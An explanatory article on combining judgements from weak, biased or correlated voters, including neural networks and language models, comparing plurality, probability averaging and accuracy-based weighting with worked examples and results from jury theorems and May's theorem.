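# Combining weak and biased voters without an answer key: when other rules beat plurality

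## The three rules and the missing answer key

Aggregation means combining several judgements on one question into a single group answer. Juries do this, and so do panels of doctors who read the same scan. Engineers do it with software when they train several neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples) and merge their outputs, or put one question to several large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A voter is any person or program whose judgement counts towards the group answer. The voters choose from a fixed list of options, and a rule turns their judgements into the answer.

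The most familiar rule, plurality, picks the answer with the most votes. It needs no information about the voters, but it can fail when they do barely better than guessing or when most of them share a mistake. Other rules use more information, such as how sure each voter is or how well each voter did in the past. Measuring past performance requires an answer key, a set of questions with known correct answers, but people often want a group judgement when they have no such key. The question is when, if ever, another rule beats plurality without an answer key.

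### Votes, probabilities and the rules that combine them

A voter can report a judgement as a hard vote, which names one option, or as a probability output, which gives every option a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Kuncheva (2001) makes the same distinction between class labels and "soft labels" in *Combining classifiers*, a survey of ways to merge pattern-recognition programs. Anyone who has the probabilities can work out the hard vote, which normally goes to the option with the highest probability, but a hard vote doesn't reveal the probabilities. In elections, cumulative voting closely resembles the probability output. *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives* (2011) describes it as a system in which each voter spreads weights that sum to 1 over the options.

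Suppose there are n voters. Let v(i, j) equal 1 if voter i votes for option j and 0 otherwise, and let p(i, j) be the probability that voter i gives to option j. Plurality picks the option with the most votes, which is the one with the largest

V(j) = v(1, j) + v(2, j) + … + v(n, j).

With two options, plurality is the same thing as majority rule. Output averaging picks the option with the highest average probability, the largest

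P(j) = [p(1, j) + p(2, j) + … + p(n, j)] / n.

Averaging is only one way to merge probabilities, and using another can change which class wins. In an example of Kuncheva's, five classifiers give probabilities to three classes, and the averages are 0.16, 0.46 and 0.42, so the second class wins. Taking the minimum, maximum or product of each class's five probabilities makes the third class win, because one classifier gave that class all its probability and the other two none.

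Loss-based weighting gives some voters more say than others. It picks the option with the largest

W(j) = w(1)·v(1, j) + w(2)·v(2, j) + … + w(n)·v(n, j),

where the weight w(i) is larger the smaller voter i's loss. A loss is a measure of error on some set of questions. A common one is the log loss, the average of −ln(the probability that the voter gave to the correct option). A voter who is always certain and always right has a log loss of 0, and one who always spreads probability evenly over three options has a log loss of ln 3, about 1.10. The simplest weight is 1/loss. For two-option questions and independent voters of known accuracy p, the best weight is the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)), a result that Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit to Nitzan and Paroush.

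Three networks judging one question are enough to make these rules disagree:

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | votes A |
| Network 2 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | votes A |
| Network 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | votes B |
| Plurality (votes) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Output averaging | 0.343 | 0.607 | 0.050 | B |
| 1/loss weights, losses 1.4, 1.4, 0.35 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 0 | B |
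| 1/loss weights, losses 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0 | A |

Plurality counts each of the first two networks as a full vote for A, although both only narrowly put A ahead of B. Their combined margin for A is only 0.06. Any third network that put B ahead of A by more than that would have given B the higher average, so B's win does not depend on the figure of 0.90. If the first two networks had each put A ahead by 0.45, the third network's margin of 0.85 for B would not have been enough.

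The weighted vote depends instead on the third network's loss. B wins as long as that loss stays below 0.7, half the loss of each of the others, because only then does the third network's weight exceed the other two combined. If the figures are log losses, a loss of 0.35 corresponds to a probability of about 0.70 on the correct option, while the first two networks did worse than if they had given every option equal probability.

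The table doesn't show whether A or B is correct. How much to trust the third network's confidence depends largely on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, that confidence is real evidence for B. If it is habitually overconfident, averaging lets the most overconfident network decide the close cases.

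Rounding to hard votes can also cause errors when every voter agrees. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) considers a language model that emulates an electorate by giving each citizen a probability of voting Democratic. Researchers run the model several times and combine the runs. In the paper's example, the true Democratic share of a group is 60%, and the runs reproduce it in expectation. Averaging the probabilities also gives 60%, but a majority vote among the runs assigns every citizen to the Democrats and gives 100%, an error of 40 percentage points. The paper proves that the averaged estimate of a group's share is never further off than the runs are on average. This guarantee does not extend to picking one correct option, and in the three-network case averaging gets the question wrong if the answer is A.

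### Weak, biased and correlated voters

A weak voter is only slightly more accurate than random guessing, so what counts as weak depends on the number of options. For example, a weak voter might be right 52% of the time on a two-option question and 27% of the time on a four-option question.

A biased voter's errors lean systematically towards particular options or particular kinds of question. For example, a network might label most blurred animal photographs "dog". Accuracy alone does not reveal this bias, which can greatly affect the result of a vote. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies plurality voting over a model's repeated answers to the same item, and compares cases in which each answer is equally likely to be correct but the errors are distributed differently. Suppose a question has three options and each answer has a 40% chance of being correct. If all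 the errors land on one wrong option, the probabilities are (0.4, 0.6, 0), and if they split evenly, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). By the paper's formulas, three votes give the correct answer 35.2% of the time in the first case and 42.4% in the second. As votes are added, plurality's accuracy approaches zero in the first case and one in the second. With two options, the errors cannot be distributed differently because there is only one wrong option.

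Voters have correlated errors when they get the same questions wrong more often than independent voters would. Suppose three voters are each wrong on 10% of two-option questions. If they err independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If they are three copies of one network, the majority is wrong on 10%, because the extra copies add no information.

Bias and correlation often occur together, because voters with the same bias tend to fail on the same questions, but they are separate properties. Two biased voters may lean towards different wrong options, so their errors partly cancel, and unbiased voters may all do badly on the same unclear photographs.

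### Where the correct answer is

Sometimes people learn the answers to past questions, as when a weather office that combines several forecasting models finds out every evening whether it rained. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) formalizes this setting. In each round, the voters rank the options, a voting rule combines the weighted rankings to pick a winner, and the group then learns the losses. A voter's loss is the loss of the option that would have won if that voter's ranking had carried all the weight. The paper examines which voting rules allow the weights to be updated so that the group's average loss approaches that of the best voter.

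All three rules are available in such a setting, but the weights still depend on estimated accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich treat known accuracies and accuracies estimated from data as separate problems. A weight based on old questions also helps with a new one only if the voter's reliability carries over. The answer key costs money, too. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), on combining language models, points out that measuring a model's expected accuracy takes many ground-truth answers, while putting the same question to more models is much cheaper. This is why there is interest in label-free estimation, which tries to infer voters' reliability from their answers alone.

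In other cases a correct answer exists, but the people deciding can't see it. A defendant either committed the act or did not, and the jury may never find out. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models such a case. Experts vote on a two-option issue with one right answer, which is never revealed, and a set of judges estimates how competent the experts are. The judges are fallible too, and their mistakes bias their estimates. Plurality and output averaging work here unchanged, but loss-based weighting needs a substitute for the losses. In the three-network example, the figures 1.4 and 0.35 would be missing.

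There may also be no correct answer at all. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was right or wrong, yet the answers of some pairs of models correlated at up to 0.35. Agreement among voters is therefore weak evidence that a correct answer exists.

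Questions of value are a less artificial example of questions that may have no correct answer. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, call questions of AI ethics and value alignment "inherently subjective". Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, warn more cautiously that assuming a ground truth may be a basic mistake where people have legitimate differences of opinion. Philosophers who believe that moral questions have correct answers would dispute some of these cases and say that the answer is just hard to see. But if there is no correct answer, "error", "loss" and "weak voter" lose their meaning, and unequal weights need another justification, such as how much each person has at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result of Brighouse and Fleurbaey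 that, on two-option decisions, weights proportional to the voters' stakes maximise total utility.

Without an answer key, a group can still check whether a rule is stable. Berker and colleagues split the voters at random into two halves, apply each candidate rule to both halves, and keep the rule whose two outputs differ least. When they generated data from known statistical models, the method selected the best statistical estimator for the model where it could. But a stable rule can still be inaccurate, because voters who share a bias will produce the same wrong answer in both halves. A rule that ignored the voters and always returned the same output would also be perfectly stable, so the method considers only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike.

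### What goes into the rule and what the experimenter knows

Researchers can use an answer key to test a rule meant for use without one. They collect judgements on questions with known answers, give the rule only the judgements, and then compare its output with the key.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) tested a rule that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. In its basic form, surprisingly popular voting picks the option that gets more support than people predicted, without using the correct answer. The researchers then measured errors against the true rankings, averaging over 60 questions, and found that the rule did significantly better than conventional voting.

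For an especially clean version of the test, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues assembled forecasting questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended but before the test was built. The answers were therefore available to the scorers but not to the models or the combination rules. Every rule the researchers tried performed at chance level on these questions.

Answers can easily leak into a method that is supposed to work without them. Suppose a researcher tries twenty label-free rules on one set of questions and publishes the best performer. None of the rules used the answers, but the researcher used them to choose the winner, so its published score is probably too high. Computing a voter's weight from its losses on the test questions is a more direct form of the same mistake. Plurality has no settings to adjust, so these leaks tend to favour its rivals.

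When the voters are neural networks, "without an answer key" means only that the combining step uses no labels. The networks themselves have usually learned from labelled examples, and Kuncheva assumes a labelled data set for designing both the individual classifiers and the combiner. When a rule is used on questions whose answers nobody has, its accuracy on those questions cannot be measured, so confidence in it has to come from tests on other questions, which may not resemble them.

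### Truth and fairness as standards for a rule

Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, has more than one standard for judging a rule. An epistemic standard measures how often the rule gives the correct answer. The jury theorems use this standard. Condorcet's original version, from 1785, shows that if voters are independent, equally competent and each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A procedural standard is whether the rule meets certain conditions of fairness, and it applies even when there is no correct answer.

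The central procedural result for two options is a theorem that May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, published in the journal *Econometrica*. It uses four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
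- Neutrality: if every vote switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result does not move against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives a short proof. By anonymity, the result can depend only on the number of votes for each option. Now suppose the numbers are equal and the rule picks A. By neutrality, reversing every vote must make B win. But the reversal leaves the numbers unchanged, so A must still win. This is a contradiction, so equal numbers must give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for A turns the tie into a win for A, and further votes for A preserve that win. The same argument works for B.

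Majority rule is therefore the natural baseline for a group that has only one vote from each member and no reason to trust some members more than others or to favour either option. The theorem does not show how often the majority is right.

Loss-based weighting violates anonymity whenever unequal weights can change the result. If the first and third networks in the example swapped ballots, a vote for A would carry the large weight and the result would change to A, even though the count would still be two to one for A. Output averaging treats voters alike and options alike, but May's theorem doesn't cover it because it takes probabilities as input rather than votes. Averaging can overrule a majority even with two options. For example, if three voters give A probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, A wins the vote two to one, but the average favours B.

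Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that, with more than two options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality and adding up ranks from ranked ballots. Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, showed that if each voter may only name one option or abstain, plurality is the only rule that satisfies generalised versions of the four conditions. When voters may approve of several options, a parallel argument supports approval voting instead. Goodin and List also concede that some of the conditions may need relaxing where there is a legitimate asymmetry between voters, as on certain expert panels. A reliable record of the experts' past losses would provide such an asymmetry.

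## Proofs about plurality with weak, biased and correlated voters

May's theorem singles out majority rule on grounds of fairness. Jury theorems address whether the majority is also likely to be right, which depends on the voters. Each one starts from assumptions about how accurate the voters are and how their errors are related, and derives how often the group will be right. Plurality needs no answer key, but without one a group can't easily check these assumptions.

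### Condorcet's theorem

Let p, which Condorcet's theorem takes to be above 1/2, be the probability that any one of the independent voters is right on a two-option question. For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

M(n) = the sum, over every k from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n, k)·p^k·(1−p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The theorem states that M(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. Voters who are right 55% of the time give a majority that is right 57% of the time with 3 voters, 63% with 11 and 84% with 101.

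M(n) rises because adding two voters to an odd group is more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. The two new voters can change the result only if the first n voters were split by one vote. They correct a wrong majority if the right side was one vote short and both of them are right. They overturn a right majority if it led by one vote and both of them are wrong. If n = 2m+1, the first event has probability C(n, m)·p^(m+2)·(1−p)^(m+1) and the second has probability C(n, m)·p^(m+1)·(1−p)^(m+2), so the first is more likely exactly when p > 1−p. M(n) approaches 1 by the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes converges to p, which is above one half.

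The same argument shows that when each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy tends to zero as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time with 11 voters and 16% with 101.

The theorem applies to weak voters, but it takes many of them to make the majority reliable. The share of right votes exceeds one half by p − 1/2 on average, and its standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of voters needed grows roughly as 1/(p − 1/2)². A majority vote needs about 160 voters to be right 90% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, and about 1,000 if each is right 52% of the time. A panel of five or ten weak voters is therefore only a little more accurate than one of them, even if they are independent.

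### More than two options

With more than two options, a voter can be right less than half the time and still be useful. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting over k options. It still assumes independent and identical voters, but instead of requiring each voter to be right more than half the time, it requires each to be more likely to choose the correct option than to choose any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely plurality winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. With ten options, a voter who picks the correct one 12% of the time and each of the others about 9.8% of the time meets the condition.

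This again follows from the law of large numbers, applied to every option at once. As the number of voters grows, each option's share of the vote approaches the probability that a voter chooses it, so the option with the highest probability eventually gets the most votes. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, going from three voters to 101 raises plurality's accuracy from 42% to about 82%.

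How fast this happens depends on how popular the leading wrong option is. Let a be the probability that a voter picks the correct option and b the probability that they pick the leading wrong one. After n votes, the correct option's expected lead is n(a − b), with a standard deviation of about the square root of n(a + b). The lead becomes reliable once n is well above (a + b)/(a − b)². For voters who are right 40% of the time, that quantity is 70 if b is 0.30, but 7,900 if b is 0.39.

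If a wrong option is more popular than the correct one, adding votes makes plurality more certain to pick a wrong answer. Votes can show which option is most popular but not whether it is correct, which List and Goodin's condition in effect assumes.

### Voters who lean towards one answer

Condorcet's assumptions can fail even when every voter's average accuracy is above one half. Suppose that the correct answer is "yes" for half the items in a set and "no" for the other half. Every voter is right on 95% of the "yes" items and 40% of the "no" items, and the voters err independently on any one item. Each voter is right 67.5% of the time overall. But each voter has a 60% chance of voting "yes" on a "no" item, so a large group nearly always gets those items wrong. It nearly always gets the "yes" items right, so its accuracy tends to 50% as the group grows.

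| Voters | Majority rule | "Yes" only above 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 82.1% |
| 11 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 101 | 51.1% | over 99.9% |

The independence assumption fails across the whole set of items, because if one voter is right, the item is probably a "yes" and the others are probably right too. Looking at each kind of item separately restores independence, but then the voters must be better than chance on each kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this requirement conditional competence. It is stricter than being right more than half the time on average, and an accuracy of 40% on "no" items violates it.

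The last column of the table shows a repair. Suppose k of the n voters say "yes". The chance of that pattern of votes on a "yes" item, divided by its chance on a "no" item, is

(0.95/0.60)^k × (0.05/0.40)^(n−k).

Since the two kinds of item are equally common, the group should answer "yes" when this ratio exceeds 1. Taking logarithms gives 0.460·k > 2.079·(n − k), and so

k/n > 2.079/(2.079 + 0.460) ≈ 0.82.

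A group of eleven voters should answer "yes" only if at least ten of them vote "yes". The exact cut-off hardly matters, because lowering it to nine reduces accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.3%. In a very large group, any cut-off between 60% and 95% of the votes would work.

Using the rule still requires knowing roughly where those two rates lie. The group could estimate them from an answer key, but without one it has to infer them from the pattern of votes, which takes further assumptions. Knowing each voter's overall accuracy is not enough, because all the voters here are equally accurate. Weights based on overall loss would therefore be equal and would reproduce the majority's mistakes. The rule treats voters alike but options differently, so in May's terms it satisfies anonymity but not neutrality.

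A cut-off can also do harm. Suppose half the voters lean towards "yes" as before, and the other half lean the opposite way, with 40% accuracy on "yes" items and 95% on "no" items. Each voter is as biased as in the first group and has the same overall accuracy. But the expected share of right votes is now 67.5% on every item, so the majority vote of a large group is almost always right. Under the 82% rule, this group would answer "no" to everything and score 50%. Majority rule fails in the first group because the voters are biased in the same direction, which can't be inferred from the size of their bias or their average accuracy.

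The mix of items also matters, and it can mislead anyone testing a rule. If nine items in ten were "yes" items, a large majority of the original voters would be right 90% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a single voter. A researcher with such a test set would conclude that majority voting works. If nine items in ten were "no" items, the same large majority would be right 10% of the time, compared with 45.5% for a single voter.

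### Voters who err together

Votes can be dependent, in the sense that matters for the theorems, even when people vote secretly and in separate rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never influence one another may still have seen the same misleading witness, learned the same method or worked in the same noisy room. Such common causes usually make their errors coincide.

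Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 84% of the time. If three of them are instead always right or wrong together, they form a majority by themselves, so the group is right only 70% of the time and the other two votes never change the result. If the group knew about the bloc, it could count the three as one voter, and the majority of the resulting three independent votes would be right 78% of the time. The group can see that the three always agree, but that doesn't show whether they share errors, because voters who were always right would agree just as often.

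Copying doesn't have to be so complete to do damage. Suppose each voter first forms an independent opinion, right with probability p, and then with probability f drops it and copies a leader who is also right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, any other voter is right with probability (1 − f)·p. A large group overrules the mistaken leader only if this is more than 1/2, which requires

f < 1 − 1/(2p).

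The limit on copying is about 29% for voters who are right 70% of the time, but only 9% for voters who are right 55% of the time. Past the limit, a group large enough to average out chance is no more accurate than its leader. Weak voters reach the limit with less copying because their accuracy is only slightly above one half.

A standard way to express the cost of correlation is the effective number of votes. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two voters. The variance of the share of right votes is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

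[n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p)]/n² = p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With m independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 11 voters are worth 5.5 independent ones, 101 are worth 9.2, and the limit is 10. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3. Language models' errors are often correlated, so a large panel of them can be a poor use of money.

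The formula describes how much the vote share varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In the group with the bloc of three, the average correlation over all ten pairs is 0.3, which gives 2.3 effective votes, but the majority is no more accurate than one voter. For the voters who lean towards "yes", the correlation across the set is about 0.34, which limits the group to 2.9 effective votes. Three independent voters at 67.5% would give a correct majority 75% of the time, but the real majority's accuracy falls to 50%. Two groups with the same average accuracy and the same correlation can perform differently, depending on which errors coincide.

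If a theorem treats each set of circumstances separately, with the shared evidence and other common causes fixed, the remaining errors may well be independent. But some circumstances are misleading, such as when a convincing witness is lying, and in those most voters are probably wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independence and competence are in tension because fixing more of the circumstances makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters beat chance in every case.

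The entry avoids this problem with a weaker assumption, "tendency to competence". Accuracy may fall below one half in some circumstances, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but they no longer approach certainty. Suppose voters are right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 25% of the time on the misleading fifth. A single voter is right on 65% of all questions and a majority of 11 on 78%. No group can exceed 80%, because large groups almost always get the misleading questions wrong. This assumption seems more realistic than Condorcet's. It still doesn't cover the "yes"-leaning voters, whose accuracy is 10 points below one half on half the items and never exactly 10 points above it.

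### When plurality is hard to beat

Majority rule is optimal when voters are independent, equally accurate, better than chance and unbiased, and the two answers are equally likely before the vote. The log-odds weights are then equal, so weighting the votes gives the same result as majority rule.

When voters' accuracies differ, majority rule can be less accurate than the best voter. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives the example of five independent experts with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Their majority is right 82% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the 90% expert alone. The loss is usually smaller. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a result by Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi that majority rule comes close to the best possible accuracy when voters' accuracies come from certain distributions lying entirely above one half. This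 no longer holds if some voters may be below one half, because majority rule counts votes that the best rule would ignore or reverse.

Abramowitz and colleagues simulated majority rule 100,000 times in each setting. They drew voters' accuracies evenly between 50.1% and 99.9%. Majority rule was right 89.7% of the time with five voters and 95.0% with nine. They then added a judge, whose accuracy came from the same range and who weighted each voter by the probability that the voter would agree with the judge. The weighted vote was right 93.6% of the time with five voters and 98.0% with nine. With five much weaker voters, averaging 58% accuracy, majority rule was right 64.7% of the time, and adding the judge raised this to 67.3%.

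These simulations showed a possible gain, but they assumed that the judge knew the exact probabilities of agreement and was always better than chance. In a second set of simulations, the researchers chose the judge from a fixed group of 5 or 11, so gaining a judge meant losing a voter. When they drew accuracies uniformly from ranges with various lower limits, this trade made the group less accurate in almost all cases. A judge who is worse than chance gives negative weights to the good voters. With some other distributions of accuracy, a single judge helped.

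A different kind of argument for majority rule starts from ignorance. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, ask which rule a group should use if it sees only the number of votes for each option and doesn't know how good or how lopsided the voters' evidence is. In their model each voter sees some private evidence and correctly works out the probability q that the answer is "yes". The voter then votes "yes" with probability

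1/(1 + e^(2λ(1 − 2q))).

The number λ measures the voter's rationality. At λ = 0 the vote is a coin toss, and when λ is large the voter almost always picks the option they think is more likely. At λ = 1.7, a voter who is 60% sure of an option votes for it 66% of the time, and one who is 90% sure votes for it 94% of the time. All voters share the same λ and, given the true answer, their evidence is independent and equally good.

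The paper scores a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A rule's regret is how far its expected score falls below that of the best rule for someone who knows exactly how evidence and votes are distributed. Regret depends on that distribution, so the paper looks for the rule whose largest regret is smallest. This "minimax regret" rule is majority voting whenever λ is at or below a threshold g(n) that depends on the size of the group. For one or two voters, it is majority voting for every λ. Solving the paper's inequality numerically gives a threshold of about 2.6 for three voters and 1.7 for five, and the threshold keeps falling as the group grows. An even group has the same threshold as the odd group one smaller, because the extra voter adds nothing when ties are settled by a coin toss.

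The proof pairs every situation with its mirror image, in which "yes" and "no" swap roles. A cut-off that suits one may fail in the other, and below the threshold no rule does better than majority voting on the pair as a whole. This no longer holds when voters are highly rational. If they say "yes" only when the evidence is conclusive, a single "yes" among five settles the question, but a majority vote ignores it. When voters are noisy, a lone "yes" could easily be a mistake.

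This is a good argument for plurality among weak, independent voters when nobody knows which way they lean, but it concerns the worst case, and the majority it recommends may still often be wrong. It also leaves out strong bias. The model's voters reason correctly from their evidence and slip equally easily in both directions. Below the thresholds for three or more voters, they cannot be as lopsided on a balanced set as the voters in the example who are right on 95% of "yes" items and 40% of "no" items. The theorem therefore doesn't justify majority rule in that example.

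Huang and colleagues also prove that a group of noisy voters can beat a group of perfectly rational ones. In their example, "yes" is correct 25% of the time. Every voter gets a weak hint of "yes" when "yes" is correct, and each voter gets the same hint half the time when "no" is correct. Given the hint, "yes" still has only a 40% chance, so rational voters always say "no", and the group is right 75% of the time under any voting rule. Noisy voters with λ = 2.5 say "yes" 27% of the time when they get the hint, so the number of "yes" votes is evidence about which answer is correct.

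Majority voting makes little use of this information. By the paper's formulas, three such voters reach 75.6%, and majority voting with many voters falls back to 75%, because "yes" votes are in the minority whichever answer is correct. A rule based on the voters' known rates could do far better. With 101 voters, answering "yes" when at least 22 of them vote "yes" would be right about 96% of the time. Noise preserved the information in this case, but extracting it took the same kind of knowledge as setting the 82% cut-off.

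The paper's empirical test used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, and varied its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In the first task, the model was given the colour of a ball and had to identify which of two boxes it came from. The researchers ran 400 versions of this task 20 times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The second task was a set of 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each also answered 20 times at each temperature. Single answers were slightly better at temperature 0, but higher temperatures did better when three or five answers were combined by majority or plurality. This makes sense because at temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so extra votes add almost nothing.

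These results support the claim that some randomness helps a vote. They give little evidence about whether plurality is the best rule, because the test compared it only with following one answer picked at random. The model was also too consistent for the theorem to apply. Its fitted λ on the box task was 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1, far above the thresholds for three and five voters. The paper's calculations for five voters go up to λ = 5, and within that range a more complex rule already has a smaller worst-case regret than majority voting once λ is high enough.

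One example in the paper shows the risk of repeated votes from a single model. On a question about mixing two alloys, the model chose the same wrong option in 19 of 20 answers at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it chose that option 16 times and the correct one 4 times. The paper presents this as a case where randomness lets the group sometimes find the right answer. But a single answer drawn from those 20 is correct 20% of the time, while the plurality of five drawn from them is correct only about 3% of the time.

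## Proofs about weighting voters when correct answers are known

Plurality gives an expert and someone who is almost guessing one vote each. A group with an answer key can measure how accurate each voter is and give the better ones more weight. If the voters are independent, the best weights follow from Bayes' rule.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Voter i is right with probability p(i), whichever option is correct. If A is correct, the probability of the votes that the group sees is the product of p(i) for every voter who chose A and 1 − p(i) for every voter who chose B. If B is correct, p(i) and 1 − p(i) swap places. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are the ratio of these two probabilities:

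odds of A = [product of p(i)/(1 − p(i)) over A's voters] / [product of p(i)/(1 − p(i)) over B's voters].

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should choose the option whose voters have the larger total of

w(i) = ln(p(i)/(1 − p(i))).

Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Abramowitz and colleagues also credit Shapley and Grofman (1984). No rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable option for every possible set of votes.

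A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy. It is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, and has no upper limit. Below 50% it is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (2022), Bai, Wang and colleagues prefer to ignore voters below 50%, because a malicious voter with a negative weight could push the group towards a wrong answer by voting correctly.

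The derivation can be adapted to other cases. If A is more likely than B before the vote, the group adds the logarithm of the prior odds of A over B to A's total. If a voter's accuracy depends on which option is correct, a vote for A and a vote for B need different weights. The 82% cut-off for the "yes"-leaning voters came from this difference. In *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, Dietrich proves a similar result for voters who report something other than a vote, such as a degree of belief.

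With k options, suppose that a voter who errs is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong ones. A vote for option j then has probability p if j is correct and (1 − p)/(k − 1) if it is not. The ratio of these two gives the weight

w = ln((k − 1)p/(1 − p)).

This weight is zero when p = 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. On a four-option question, a voter who is right 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69, whereas the two-option formula would give −0.41. Bai and colleagues use the two-option weight for any number of options, so they would discard this voter.

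The choice of formula can also change the winner among good voters. Suppose one voter with 80% accuracy disagrees with two voters who have 60% accuracy and agree with each other. With two options, the single voter has a weight of 1.39 against 0.81 for the pair and should win. With four options, the weights are 2.48 and 3.01, so the pair should win. The pair's agreement is stronger evidence with four options because two independent voters who are both wrong are less likely to pick the same answer when there are three wrong ones. If their errors tend to fall on one popular wrong option, the formula gives the pair too much weight.

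### One strong voter and four weak ones

Weighting helps only when accuracies differ, because equally accurate voters who beat random guessing get equal weights, which give the same result as plurality.

Now take one voter who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, on two-option questions. If the strong voter is right, the majority is right when at least two of the others are, which has probability 0.8208. If the strong voter is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which has probability 0.4752. Plurality's accuracy is therefore

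0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 = 78.6%.

The strong voter's log-odds weight is 2.20, and the other four voters' weights total 1.62. The four can never outvote the strong voter, so the weighted rule is right 90% of the time.

| Strong voter's accuracy | Plurality | Log-odds weights | What the weighted rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70.0% | 70.0% | follows the majority |
| 80% | 75.2% | 80.5% | follows the strong voter unless all four others disagree |
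| 90% | 78.6% | 90.0% | always follows the strong voter |

At 80%, the strong voter's weight falls to 1.39 and the four together can outvote it. This raises accuracy by only half a percentage point over the strong voter alone, because when all four disagree with the strong voter, they are right just 56% of the time. The four can no longer outvote the strong voter once its accuracy exceeds 83.5%. Below 69.2%, three of them are enough to win, and the weighted rule is the same as plurality.

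These results require the voters to be independent. If the four weak voters always agreed with one another, the weights in the 80% case would let them decide every question, and the group would be right only 60% of the time.

For larger groups, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the weighted rule's error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p(i) − 1/2)·w(i) over all voters. A voter with 90% accuracy adds 0.88 to Φ, and one with 60% accuracy adds 0.04. The bound is loose for small groups. For the five voters above, the bound is 59%, but the rule's real error is 10%. The bound does show that the error shrinks exponentially as Φ grows. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the error can be small only if Φ is large.

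### Weights based on a loss

People who combine neural networks often use other formulas, such as 1/loss or exp(−η·loss), where η is a positive number that sets how sharply the weight falls as the loss rises. The simplest loss is the error rate, 1 − p. Only the ratios within each column of this table matter:

| Accuracy | Log-odds | 1/error | exp(−5 × error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
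| 60% | 0.41 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 100 | 0.95 |

Neither alternative gives random guessers a weight of zero. If a voter with 80% accuracy joins four who toss coins, log-odds weights keep the group's accuracy at 80%, but 1/error weights lower it to 76% because the guessers outvote the good voter whenever all four disagree with them. Plurality lowers it to 61%.

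A weight of 1/error grows too fast as accuracy approaches 100%. It lets one voter with 99% accuracy overrule three with 90%, although the three would be right in 88% of such disagreements.

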